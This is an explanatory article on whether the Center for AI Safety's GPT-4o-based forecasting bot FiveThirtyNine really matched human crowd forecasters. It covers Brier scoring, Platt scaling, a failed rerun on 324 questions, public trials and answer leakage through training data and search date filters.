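# Did FiveThirtyNine's forecasting accuracy replicate?

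## What did the Center for AI Safety claim, and how did it test the bot?

FiveThirtyNine is a program that estimates the probability of future events. A user types in a question, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and the program searches the news, writes out arguments on both sides and returns a percentage. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit that works on AI risks, released it free to the public on September 8, 2024. It runs on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main language model. The name plays on FiveThirtyEight, the election-forecasting site that Nate Silver founded. Silver had recently said in an interview that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away.

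The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) claimed that its bot, FiveThirtyNine, beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, 2024). The evidence came from Metaculus, a platform for forecasting tournaments where members of the public submit predictions, compete for prizes and build a track record (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, went further and predicted that "AI forecasters will soon automate most prediction markets" (The Decoder, *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*). Within days, a researcher reran the bot on other questions and reported a much worse result, and critics suspected that answers had leaked into the original test.

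### From question to percentage

CAIS did not train a new model. It wrapped GPT-4o in what the forecasting company FutureSearch counted as two prompts and a very basic web search. (FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and disclosed that a thin wrapper with superhuman accuracy would make much of its own work obsolete.)

The instructions describe GPT-4o as an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting" and tell it to write search queries that might find useful news and opinion articles. The program runs the searches and gives the articles to GPT-4o, which summarizes the key facts from them and from its training. GPT-4o then lists reasons for and against the event and weighs each one by strength and salience. It combines these reasons into a tentative probability, correcting for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational. Finally, it checks that probability, adjusts it if further reasoning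 calls for it, and outputs a final figure. For "Will Trump win the 2024 US presidential election?" the final figure was 52%.

GPT-4o weighs the arguments in text and then writes a probability. No separate formula calculates that number from the weights, and it can differ from one run to the next.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

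The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call such a score "proper". No forecaster can reduce the second term, which comes from chance and is much bigger for a toss-up than for a near-certainty. A Brier score therefore means little unless you know what the questions were, and two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same ones. For a rough sense of scale, FutureSearch cites an average of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records) and 0.195 for the combined forecasts of everyone on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, and treats a gap of 0.02 as large.

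CAIS compared its bot with a crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of everyone who answered a given question. Metaculus calls its version the Community Prediction. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate of all the site's forecasters. An earlier post there, *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), says the aggregate is more accurate than any of the hundreds of people whose forecasts it combines.

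Part of that advantage comes from the arithmetic of averaging. Say one person forecasts 60%, another 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but the average of their forecasts, 75%, scores a better 0.0625. Because the Brier score squares the error, a plain average of forecasts can never score worse than its members do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. The Metaculus aggregate also gives more weight to newer predictions, as a commenter on FutureSearch's post noted, which keeps it more up to date than most of the individuals in it.

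Forecasting tests also differ in when the questions are asked. In a live test, the forecaster answers questions that are still open, and the testers wait for the outcomes. The 2023 tournament in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* was a live test with 51 Metaculus questions, in which GPT-4 competed alongside 843 people. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live testing the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but it can take months or years. A backtest (also called retrodiction) is quicker. It uses questions whose answers are already known and tries to limit the forecaster to information available at some earlier date.

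For a language model, that means controlling both what the model can look up and what is in its training data. For the training data, testers rely on the knowledge cutoff, the date when the data is said to end. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, and never meant them as a guarantee for this kind of test.

### The 177 questions

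CAIS backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events whose outcomes became known after October 2023. It took that date as GPT-4o's cutoff, as did OpenAI's documentation. One question asked whether Israel would carry out an attack on Iran before May 1, 2024, and CAIS graded the answer as no. The bot could retrieve only articles with a publication date before a set day, and according to Paleka and colleagues, a filter then discarded any that obviously contained later information.

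Phan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.7% ± 1.4 for the bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

The announcement doesn't define "accuracy" or the "±". Accuracy could be the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, or the average probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The numbers fit the first reading better. 154 right answers out of 177 is 87.0%. CAIS also gave the crowd's Brier score as 0.0952, and a well-calibrated crowd (one whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time) with that score would give the actual outcomes an average probability of about 81%, well short of 87%. This is only an inference, but if it is right, the bot's lead of 0.7 points is a little over one question.

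Accuracy is also not a proper score, as FutureSearch notes. If it measures only whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same. On the other reading, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%.

The bot's "± 1.4" is probably the spread between runs. Commenters on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a line from CAIS's technical report stating that CAIS sampled five forecasts for each question and averaged its metrics across them. The line is ambiguous, and both one commenter and FutureSearch took the forecasts to be human ones, though FutureSearch later withdrew the claim. The more natural reading is five runs of the bot, which would explain why the crowd, with only one forecast per question, has no "±". It would also mean that the bot's score is that of a typical single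 run. Averaging the five forecasts before scoring them could only have improved the bot's Brier score, so CAIS's method, if anything, put the bot at a disadvantage.

The four-page technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, also gives Brier scores, which are less favorable to the bot. The bot's original probabilities scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, scoring 0.0934, only after CAIS applied Platt scaling.

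Platt scaling is a fitted formula that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities. It turns each probability into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by a number *a*, adds a number *b*, and turns the result back into a probability, with *a* and *b* chosen to fit a set of known outcomes. When *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is 0, forecasts move further from 50%. With *a* = 1.5, for example, 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 96%. This helps a forecaster who is habitually too cautious and hurts one who is not. Scaling a forecasting system is legitimate, but CAIS scaled only the bot's forecasts, so the Brier scores show a scaled bot narrowly ahead of an unscaled crowd.

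### How much 177 questions can settle

Even if all of these numbers are exactly right, the 177 questions are a sample from the much larger set that CAIS might have asked, and another 177 would have given somewhat different results. For a forecaster who gets 87% right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 177), or about 2.5 percentage points. That is more than three times the lead. It is also well above the reported ± 1.4, which is another reason to think that figure covers something else.

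The bot and the crowd answered the same questions, so a hard batch would have hurt both, and the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagreed. CAIS's headline numbers don't include how often that happened. If they fell on opposite sides of 50% on one question in ten, the standard error of the lead would be about 2.4 points, and it would take some 8,000 questions for a lead of 0.7 points to be two standard errors above zero.

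The same is true of the Brier scores, where the scaled bot leads the crowd by 0.0018. For that lead to be two standard errors above zero on 177 shared questions, the bot's forecasts would have to match the crowd's almost exactly, with squared errors that differed by only about 0.012 on a typical question. That is roughly the difference in squared error between forecasting 85% and 90% for something that then happens.

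CAIS mostly claimed that the bot was about as accurate as the crowd. That claim requires evidence that the bot isn't much worse, not a statistically significant lead, but a test this small provides little such evidence. With a standard error of 2.4 points, the accuracy figures are compatible with a bot whose true accuracy is four points below the crowd's. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* complained that CAIS had not provided even basic significance testing.

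### What CAIS meant by "superhuman"

Phan and colleagues wrote that the bot performs about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine". This is a weaker sense of "superhuman" than "better than any person", which is how most readers would understand the word. The 177-question result compares the bot with the crowd, not with any particular person, so the claim that it beats experienced forecasters depends on the assumption that crowds outperform individuals. That assumption is reasonable for the typical forecaster but shakier for the best ones, since FutureSearch says that a few particularly keen and able people perform at roughly the level of the crowd.

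FutureSearch proposed a stricter standard, under which a superhuman forecaster must consistently outperform the crowd on a sufficiently large number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform. A forecaster that only matches the crowd is human-level, so CAIS's result would count as human-level even if taken at face value. One reader thought this bar unfairly high, given how good crowds are. The objection has some merit, since hardly any human would clear the bar either. But the word matters a good deal in an announcement aimed at the public, because readers will not usually take "superhuman" to mean tied with the crowd.

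CAIS defended the word "superhuman" by analogy with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. Researchers call image classifiers superhuman at ImageNet even though specially altered pictures can fool them. CAIS said it likewise meant "around crowd level in accuracy", not better in every respect, and it called the bot "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways".

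The announcement lists several of the bot's limitations. The bot cannot reject a question, so it will put a probability on a nonsensical one. It has no information about events missing from both its training data and the news, such as a story that exists only on the social network X. Its probabilities are not always consistent with one another. CAIS had not tested it on financial markets. CAIS also had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further on forecasting), though it thought fine-tuning might make the bot far more accurate.

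The most serious limitation CAIS admitted was that the bot "does poorly" on recent events and questions that are about to resolve. GPT-4o's training had ended long before the release, so by default the bot treated Joe Biden as a candidate in the 2024 election unless it found articles to the contrary. In September 2024, its only source for almost a year of news was whatever its searches returned.

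## What happened when others ran the bot on different questions?

Earlier in 2024, Danny Halawi was the lead author of a paper on a more elaborate forecasting system than FiveThirtyNine, and CAIS cited that paper in its technical report. Within days of FiveThirtyNine's launch, he ran CAIS's own code, including its models, prompts and search procedure, on 324 other questions, all of which had opened after November 2023. He reported on X that the bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141.

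### Comparing the two tests

The bot's 0.195 on Halawi's questions is about twice the 0.0999 it scored in CAIS's test (before Platt scaling), but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the crowd also did worse on Halawi's questions, scoring 0.141 instead of 0.0952. Either his questions were harder, or the crowd's forecasts were made earlier, when people had less information.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that even the best possible forecaster scores 0.25 on coin flips, but about 0.05 on whether a 20-sided die will land on 20. So the useful number is the gap between the bot's score and the crowd's on the same questions.

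| Test | Questions | Bot | Crowd | Bot minus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, with Platt scaling | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | −0.002 |
| CAIS, without Platt scaling | 177 | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | +0.005 |
| Halawi | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 | +0.054 |

The gap between the bot's score and the crowd's in Halawi's test is more than ten times the unscaled gap in CAIS's. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. In Halawi's test, the bot got only about halfway from that score to the crowd's, while in CAIS's test the unscaled bot got 97% of the way.

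The gap also translates roughly into percentage points. If the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the bot's extra Brier score would be the average squared distance between its forecasts and the crowd's. A gap of 0.005 would then correspond to a typical distance of about 7 points, and a gap of 0.054 to about 23 points. If the crowd's forecast were 70%, for example, the bot's might be 63% with the smaller gap and 47% with the larger one. These conversions are approximate because the crowd isn't exactly right.

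Luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain this. How likely it is depends on how much the difference between the bot's and the crowd's squared errors varies from question to question, which neither test includes in its headline figures. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 (a guess, but a reasonable one for forecasts this far apart), Halawi's gap has a standard error of 0.011 and is about five standard errors from zero. The change from CAIS's unscaled gap to Halawi's is about two and a half times its standard error, which is larger, at about 0.019, because the smaller test is noisier. Both results would be less certain if some questions depend on the same events.

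### How far to trust the rerun

Halawi's test was a second backtest rather than a live test, and he relied on CAIS's search procedure to keep later news from the bot. Any later news that got through would generally have helped the bot, so leakage is a poor explanation for such a bad result.

Other errors could have biased the comparison against the bot. If Halawi took the crowd's forecasts from a day after the cutoff for the bot's searches, the crowd had newer information. The search step could also have worked less well for him than for CAIS, leaving the bot with few articles or none. His headline figures don't rule out either possibility, and no list of the 324 questions appears to be public.

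It is also unclear whether the 0.195 is from before or after Platt scaling, though this probably makes little difference. Scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065 in CAIS's test. Metaculus later tried the same kind of adjustment on the bots in its own tournaments, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Even the larger improvement would leave the bot 0.038 behind.

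Halawi had a stake in the result, because there would have been little point in his own, much more complicated system if two prompts and a basic search could match the crowd. But few people had more practice at running this kind of test. His system had scored 0.179 against a crowd's 0.149, according to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. FutureSearch thought his paper was by far the best of the four it examined, but complained that its abstract made the 0.03 gap sound like near-parity.

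The question set in his earlier paper had a flaw, though. All of its questions had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of them could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. One example is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The same share of 324 questions would be about 12. Even if the bot had been completely wrong on all 12 and the crowd completely right, that would add only 0.037 to the gap, so a flaw of this size can't account for all of it.

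The more basic weakness is that this was one person's result, posted as a thread on social media. A LessWrong commenter found the numbers so bad that they wanted someone else to check the method or repeat the experiment before treating it as the right replication. Nobody seems to have rerun it since. Later reports of the finding all go back to the same 324 questions, although their number can make it look as if others had confirmed it. FutureSearch repeated the claim and credited Halawi, and *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* also reported it. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls it an informal finding in one place and simply a failure to replicate in another.

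CAIS doesn't seem to have answered this result. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author did reply to critics in the comments on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and defended the precautions against leakage and the word "superhuman". As of June 2026, the announcement by Phan and colleagues still gave the 177-question result and did not mention the rerun.

Halawi tested whether the result carried over to new questions, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the bot. By his figures, it did not. He did not show that CAIS had miscalculated anything. To show that, he would have had to run the code on the original 177 questions and get a different score.

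### Trials on the public website

Many people looked for mistakes in the public version of the bot. In mid-September 2024, a computational physicist posted one of the longer sets of trials on the Effective Altruism Forum and warned that forecasting was outside their field.

The physicist first asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before a given year, and moved the year forward a decade at a time. Any future in which Iran has a weapon before 2030 is also one in which it has a weapon before 2040, so the probability can't fall as the date gets later, but the bot's answers did. The bot began by giving a 25% chance that Iran already had a weapon. Its answers were the same for 2070 and 2080, dropped for 2090 and rose again for 2100. Asking whether Iran would "ever" have possessed one made almost no difference. A LessWrong user who tried the same question got 35% for 2030 and 30% for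 both 2040 and 2050. Tighter regulation in the 2030s, which another user suggested as an explanation, could make Iran less likely to have a weapon in 2040, but it couldn't make the chance of having one before 2040 lower than the chance of having one before 2030.

Some of this was noise. The physicist asked the 2030 question five times and got 30% four times and 33% once. Five tries at the 2090 question gave 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60%. Such scatter raises the expected Brier score of a single run by the variance of the answers, which is 0.012 for the 2090 question. Averaging several runs would remove most of that increase. But even if every question were as noisy as the 2090 question, noise would account for less than a quarter of the gap that Halawi found. Wording could matter more. One LessWrong user asked the bot basically the same question in several ways and got answers from 10% to 78%.

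The bot also gave poor forecasts for events that are impossible or nearly impossible. The physicist asked for the chance that the 100-metre sprint record, Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, would fall below various times by 2030. The bot gave a 15% chance that someone would beat Bolt's time, which is arguably reasonable. But its chance for a time under 7 seconds was about ten times its chance for one under 8 seconds, even though any time under 7 is also under 8. It gave a 1 in 100,000 chance for a tenth of a second, which would require running at about three times the speed of sound. When a LessWrong user asked whether two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, the bot gave a 15% chance. This can't happen, because all of California's teams play in the Western Conference, which sends only one team to the finals.

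Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported two similar failures in *Mantic Monday 9/16/24*. He asked whether Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027, and the bot gave a probability of 35%. It also gave 35% for 100,000 residents in 2028. It had found plenty of articles about the city's prospects but never worked out the current population or growth rate. Alexander also asked for the chance that Joe Biden would still be president in October 2025. The bot discussed Biden's age and health and gave 55%. Old training data doesn't seem to explain this, because when he asked about October 2029 instead, the bot's answer mentioned that Biden had dropped out of the race. Alexander guessed that the bot had confused his question with a more familiar one, about whether Biden was too old to stay in office.

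People who post examples like these have usually searched for them, and Metaculus has no questions about tenth-of-a-second sprints, so the bot could give ridiculous answers here and still do well on ordinary questions. CAIS had already admitted that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent, and said the same was true of prediction markets. The physicist also listed things the bot handled well. Its answer about Queen Elizabeth II took her death into account and gave her no chance of reaching 100. When asked a question and later its opposite, the bot usually gave probabilities that added up to within about five points of 100%.

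The Próspera answers are more worrying than the sprint times, because plenty of ordinary forecasting questions also require a current figure and a growth rate. The physicist found the same weakness when asking which source would generate the most US electricity in 2028. Natural gas was well ahead, and four years is not long enough to build many power stations. The bot's probabilities added up to more than 100%, including 15% for nuclear power. The physicist then asked ChatGPT to estimate current nuclear output, planned construction, planned closures and total demand before giving a probability, and its answer was 2%. So the underlying model could do much better when told what to calculate. FiveThirtyNine was following a prompt to weigh arguments for and against, and it weighed pro-nuclear articles against anti-nuclear ones.

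It was not obvious that the articles helped much either. The physicist put two questions to the bot and to ChatGPT without any search results:

| | China invades Taiwan by 2030 | China lands on the moon before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine | 18% | 85% |
| Same prompt, no articles | 20% | 70% |
| Simple request for an analysis and a number | 35% | 85% |
| Request for a number only | 30% | 80% |

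On the Taiwan question, the forecast seems to have depended on the prompt and not on the articles. On the moon question, the simplest requests came closest to the full bot's forecast. Because answers could move by 10 points or more between runs, two questions are too few to show whether the prompt or the articles matter. Both questions are also long-range, and a few recent articles should change long-range forecasts least.

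### Ten live forecasts

The physicist's most useful trial was a small live test on September 16, 2024. They took five questions from Manifold and five from Metaculus, most due to close within about two weeks, and recorded the bot's forecast next to the crowd's. Nobody knew the answers yet, so they could not have leaked into the bot's forecasts. The first five questions in the table are from Manifold.

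| Question | Bot | Crowd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter reaches 100 | 35% | 95% | Yes |
| The Federal Reserve cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September | 15% | 52% | Yes |
| The House impeaches Biden in his first term | 7% | 1.4% | No |
| Manchester City top the Premier League on October 1 | 85% | 82% | No |
| Vance and Walz shake hands at their debate | 65% | 83% | Yes |
| The dollar reaches 0.935 euros before October 1 | 65% | 1% | No |
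| The US declares an mpox health emergency before October 1 | 20% | 5% | No |
| A military death in a conflict between China and Taiwan, the US, the Philippines or Japan before October 1 | 30% | 1% | No |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becomes law before October 1 | 75% | 50% | No |
| Russia completely bans YouTube before October 1 | 60% | 2% | No |

The post came too early to include a score, but the outcomes are now known. The Federal Reserve cut rates by half a point on September 18. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. On October 1, Carter turned 100, Vance and Walz shook hands, and Liverpool were top of the league.

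Over the ten questions, the bot's Brier score works out at 0.35 and the crowds' at 0.12, where lower is better. The bot did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The crowds were also closer to the outcome on every question, although both were badly wrong on Manchester City.

The bot's forecasts mostly didn't account for how little time was left. The physicist had told it the date and that Carter was alive, but it still gave Carter only a 35% chance of surviving another two weeks. The dollar was worth about 0.90 euros and would have had to rise by nearly 4% in two weeks. YouTube was still not completely banned in Russia, and nothing suggested it soon would be. Forecasters can do well on questions like these just by assuming that nothing will change, as the crowds effectively did with their forecasts of 1% and 2%.

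Ten questions is a small sample, and a critic chose them. The physicist did not know the outcomes but could see the bot's answers before deciding what to publish. They also reworded some questions for clarity, so the bot and the crowd weren't always answering the same question. CAIS had said in its announcement that the bot does poorly on questions that are about to resolve. The score confirms that warning, but it is weak evidence about questions with months left to run.

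## Why might the original test have overstated the bot's accuracy?

Some critics thought that in CAIS's test, the bot had access to later information through GPT-4o's training data or its own searches. Others thought that CAIS had made the comparison with the crowd too easy for the bot.

Only a lot of leakage could explain the whole difference between CAIS's result and Halawi's. On Halawi's questions, the bot's Brier score was 0.054, or 38%, worse than the crowd's. On CAIS's 177 questions, a gap of 0.054 would have given the bot a score of 0.149, and a gap of 38% would have given it 0.132. It actually scored 0.0999. A forecaster who already knows an answer scores about zero on that question, so the bot would have had to know the answers to roughly 40 to 60 of the 177. The number would be smaller if the bot would otherwise have got those questions badly wrong.

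### What GPT-4o already knew

Halawi first objected that October 2023 was the wrong knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o. He found that its knowledge included Mike Johnson's election late that month to replace Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and he noted that Metaculus had a question about the change.

This example is weaker evidence than Halawi suggested. Johnson became Speaker on October 25, so a model with an October 31 cutoff would have that news in its training data. The example matters only if some of CAIS's questions resolved before the end of October.

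Knowledge of November would be more damaging. Commenters on Manifold, especially the AI researcher Neel Nanda, found that GPT-4o seemed to have information about an earthquake that month, according to *Mantic Monday 9/16/24*. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2023, and got the reply that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023 and asked again, they got the correct answer, November 15 in San Francisco. Officials did not announce the meeting until November 8, but in early October the press had discussed a possible November visit, so Paleka and colleagues could not confirm that this was leakage. The date might have been a guess, and the added prompt may have made a guess more likely.

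GPT-4o's training data may well have run a little past October, but a few extra weeks would not be enough to include 40 of the answers. If the 177 questions resolved at an even rate between November 2023 and August 2024 (a guess), about 18 resolved each month, so one extra month of data would include about 18 answers at most. Reaching 40 would take two or three extra months. That isn't impossible, since Paleka and colleagues think the true cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions about events after the model's release.

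### Later news in old articles

CAIS relied on a search engine to enforce its date limit. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tested Google's date filter using CAIS's own example. His first search was for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to results from before October 2023. Google dated the top result August 11, 2022, but the article included updates from April 19, 2024. He then checked CAIS's code, which read an article's publication date from its metadata (page labels that readers don't normally see). This article's metadata also gave the 2022 date, so he concluded that it would have reached the bot.

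Adam Khoja, a co-author of the technical report, replied on Manifold that CAIS had been more careful about leakage than the critics assumed. Habryka went back to the code and partly corrected himself after finding that it also checked for metadata about when an article was last updated. He still doubted that such metadata was reliable, and offered to bet that the bot would do worse in a live test than CAIS had advertised.

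His doubts about the metadata were reasonable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, describe a page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. They audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the cutoff set to the day each question opened. A language model then graded about 100 pages per question for information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

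Often the publisher had updated the page. In other cases the later information was elsewhere on the page, outside the article itself. For a question about North Korean missiles, Google returned a 2016 article alongside a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving an event out. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war.

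El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much this helps a forecaster. They gave gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major clues or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

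The clean pages made almost no difference, while about five leaky ones cut the score by more than half. These figures probably exaggerate the effect on an ordinary backtest, because El Lahib and colleagues picked questions for which Google had returned the answer, and didn't mix the leaky pages with clean ones. Pages that gave the answer away were rare, at two or three in a hundred. A bot that read ten of the hundred at random would find one for only about a tenth of all questions, but it could see many more of these pages if it read the top ten, because a page about the outcome is usually very relevant to the question.

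Paleka and colleagues give two reasons why CAIS's filter for later information was imperfect. It can miss less obvious cases, and even when it works, it can make the bot look more accurate than it is. Suppose an article pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the original and might have been misled, but the filter removes the article altogether, so it can't mislead the bot.

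Leakage can build up within weeks. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results of four search services for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026, then repeated the searches with date filters once the outcomes were known. The new results effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Those questions closed within two weeks, and many of CAIS's had probably been open for longer.

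### Did Israel attack Iran?

Israel struck Iran in April 2024, although Phan and colleagues wrote that the Israeli attack in their example "did not occur". The strike is why the article that Habryka found had updates from that month. Good Judgment Open resolved its question about whether Israel's military would strike Iranian territory before October 2024 as yes, with a closing date of April 18.

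CAIS left the word "deadly" out of its description of the question, but probably graded it correctly. The Metaculus question with the same deadline was *Will Israel carry out a deadly attack within Iran before May 1, 2024?*, and Metaculus resolved it as no.

If CAIS used this question, leakage could easily have hurt the bot's forecast on it. News of the April strike would have pushed the bot towards yes, but the right answer was no. Later information usually helps a forecaster, but not when the question depends on a detail the headlines leave out.

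### What a search engine chooses to show

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued on LessWrong that information would leak even if the bot saw only unaltered articles from before the cutoff, because the search engine ranks old articles by how important they seem now. If Israel attacks Iran, for example, articles that predicted an attack move up the search results, and many that dismissed the idea fall too low to be seen. The bot would then read a selection of articles skewed towards what happened.

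Paleka and colleagues looked for signs that search rankings leak later information. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They call such cases strong hypotheses, not proof. A filter that checks articles one by one can't solve the problem, because the individual articles are fine and the leak comes from their ranking. Even storing old pages isn't enough if a current search engine ranks them. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch's own backtest, which uses stored pages, has this weakness. Tao and colleagues avoided it by saving the search results while the questions were open. Nobody seems to have measured how much ranking helped FiveThirtyNine.

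The bot may also have been able to read the crowd's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can find human forecasts in its training data or search results and copy them, which makes matching the crowd's accuracy meaningless. For this reason, Tao and colleagues hide any search result that shows a question's market price. There is no direct evidence that FiveThirtyNine copied human forecasts.

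### The choice of questions

Critics complained that CAIS hadn't explained how it chose its 177 questions. Halawi's earlier paper had started from 48,754 questions on five platforms, and CAIS had helped build a test set with thousands. Most of those were too old to use with GPT-4o, but Halawi found 324 that were recent enough for his rerun.

CAIS reportedly required at least 20 forecasters per question, which a commenter on Manifold thought too few for a real crowd. This low minimum probably matters little. If individual forecasts scatter around the group's view with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a plain average of 20 people has a Brier score about 0.002 worse than the average of a huge crowd (0.2² / 20). That difference is about the size of the scaled bot's lead, but a small fraction of the gap in Halawi's test.

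The same commenter also raised a more serious problem, that CAIS apparently didn't check whether those 20 people had kept their forecasts up to date. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, but that doesn't help if there are none. On a neglected question, the bot could beat the crowd just by reading more recent news.

The fact that a question resolved early can also reveal its answer, as with the question about civil war in Sudan in Halawi's earlier set. This helps a forecaster only if it has information that it is being backtested, and nothing suggests that FiveThirtyNine had such information.

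### Platt scaling

CAIS adjusted the bot's probabilities with Platt scaling but did not adjust the crowd's. FutureSearch suggested it would be fairer to scale both and see whether the bot still won. Scaling might well have improved the crowd's forecasts, because averaging forecasts from people with different evidence tends to give a number too close to 50%, and Platt scaling can correct that.

CAIS may also have fitted the formula to the same questions it used for the test. Fitting two numbers to 177 outcomes would improve a Brier score of about 0.1 on those outcomes by roughly 0.001 on average, even if the forecasts needed no correction. If CAIS did reuse the questions, the fitting alone could account for more than half of the scaled bot's 0.0018 lead.

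The dispute affects only the claim that the bot beat the crowd on Brier score, since the two were close even without scaling.

### FutureSearch's critique

Four days after the launch, FutureSearch published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which collected many of these objections. The company had declared its commercial interest in the question. Nikos Bosse, Peter Mühlbacher, Lawrence Phillips and Dan Schwarz wrote the post. Bosse also advised on the statistics for *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, a post about Metaculus's track record that called CAIS's methodology "highly contested".

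They listed four warning signs for claims of human-level or superhuman forecasting:

- The bot fails to find current information.
- It finds current information of low quality, which they said confuses language models even more than people.
- It doesn't do the simple calculations that many questions need, such as working out how often similar events have happened.
- The test is a backtest.

Only the last of these is a flaw in the test. The others are reasons to expect a bot to forecast badly. A bot with a very basic search and no calculations shouldn't match the crowd, so if it appears to in a backtest, it's natural to suspect leakage.

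FutureSearch's case against FiveThirtyNine in particular was short, citing Halawi's result, examples of poor forecasts, signs of contaminated data and the one-sided Platt scaling. FutureSearch did not rerun the bot, so its post adds no new evidence about accuracy. The post also misread CAIS's five forecasts per question as human forecasts. If that had been true, the headline comparison would have been worthless, but FutureSearch withdrew the claim the same day, after readers objected.

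The post criticized two other papers besides Halawi's earlier one. It faulted Schoenegger and colleagues for testing only 31 questions and for defining "equivalent" so loosely that always answering 50% would qualify. It faulted Hsieh and colleagues for relying on Google's date filter and for comparing their forecasts with those of a weak crowd.

FutureSearch concluded that the best bots of the time could already be better than average or even experienced forecasters, but that it was "very unlikely" that any came close to the crowd or to a forecaster in Metaculus's top 2%. It based this on the four papers, Metaculus's tournament for bots, anecdotes and its own preliminary tests, which it admitted were not rigorous. FutureSearch therefore found a good part of what CAIS had said plausible, since CAIS had also claimed that its bot beat experienced forecasters.

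### What can explain the gap?

Halawi used CAIS's search code, so updated articles and biased rankings could have inflated the bot's scores in both tests. They don't explain why it scored so much better in CAIS's. Leakage could have been worse in CAIS's test if its questions were older. El Lahib and colleagues found information from after the cutoff in 46% of pages for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, and in 27% for cutoffs in 2025. But CAIS's questions and Halawi's were probably only months apart, so any difference in leakage due to their age should be small.

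The knowledge cutoff would better explain the difference between the two tests' results. Halawi's questions all opened after November 2023, so a model whose training data ran a few weeks past its stated cutoff would have had an advantage only in CAIS's test.

CAIS's questions also seem to have been easier, judging by the crowd's scores. When the outcome is fairly obvious, the bot and the crowd both get it right and the gap between them shrinks. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the crowd's score, Halawi's gap of 0.054 becomes about 0.036 on CAIS's questions. If GPT-4o also had 18 of the answers in advance, the gap falls to about 0.023. CAIS's actual gap, before scaling, was 0.005. By the estimate given earlier, the remaining 0.018 is about one standard error for the difference between the two tests, so luck could account for it.

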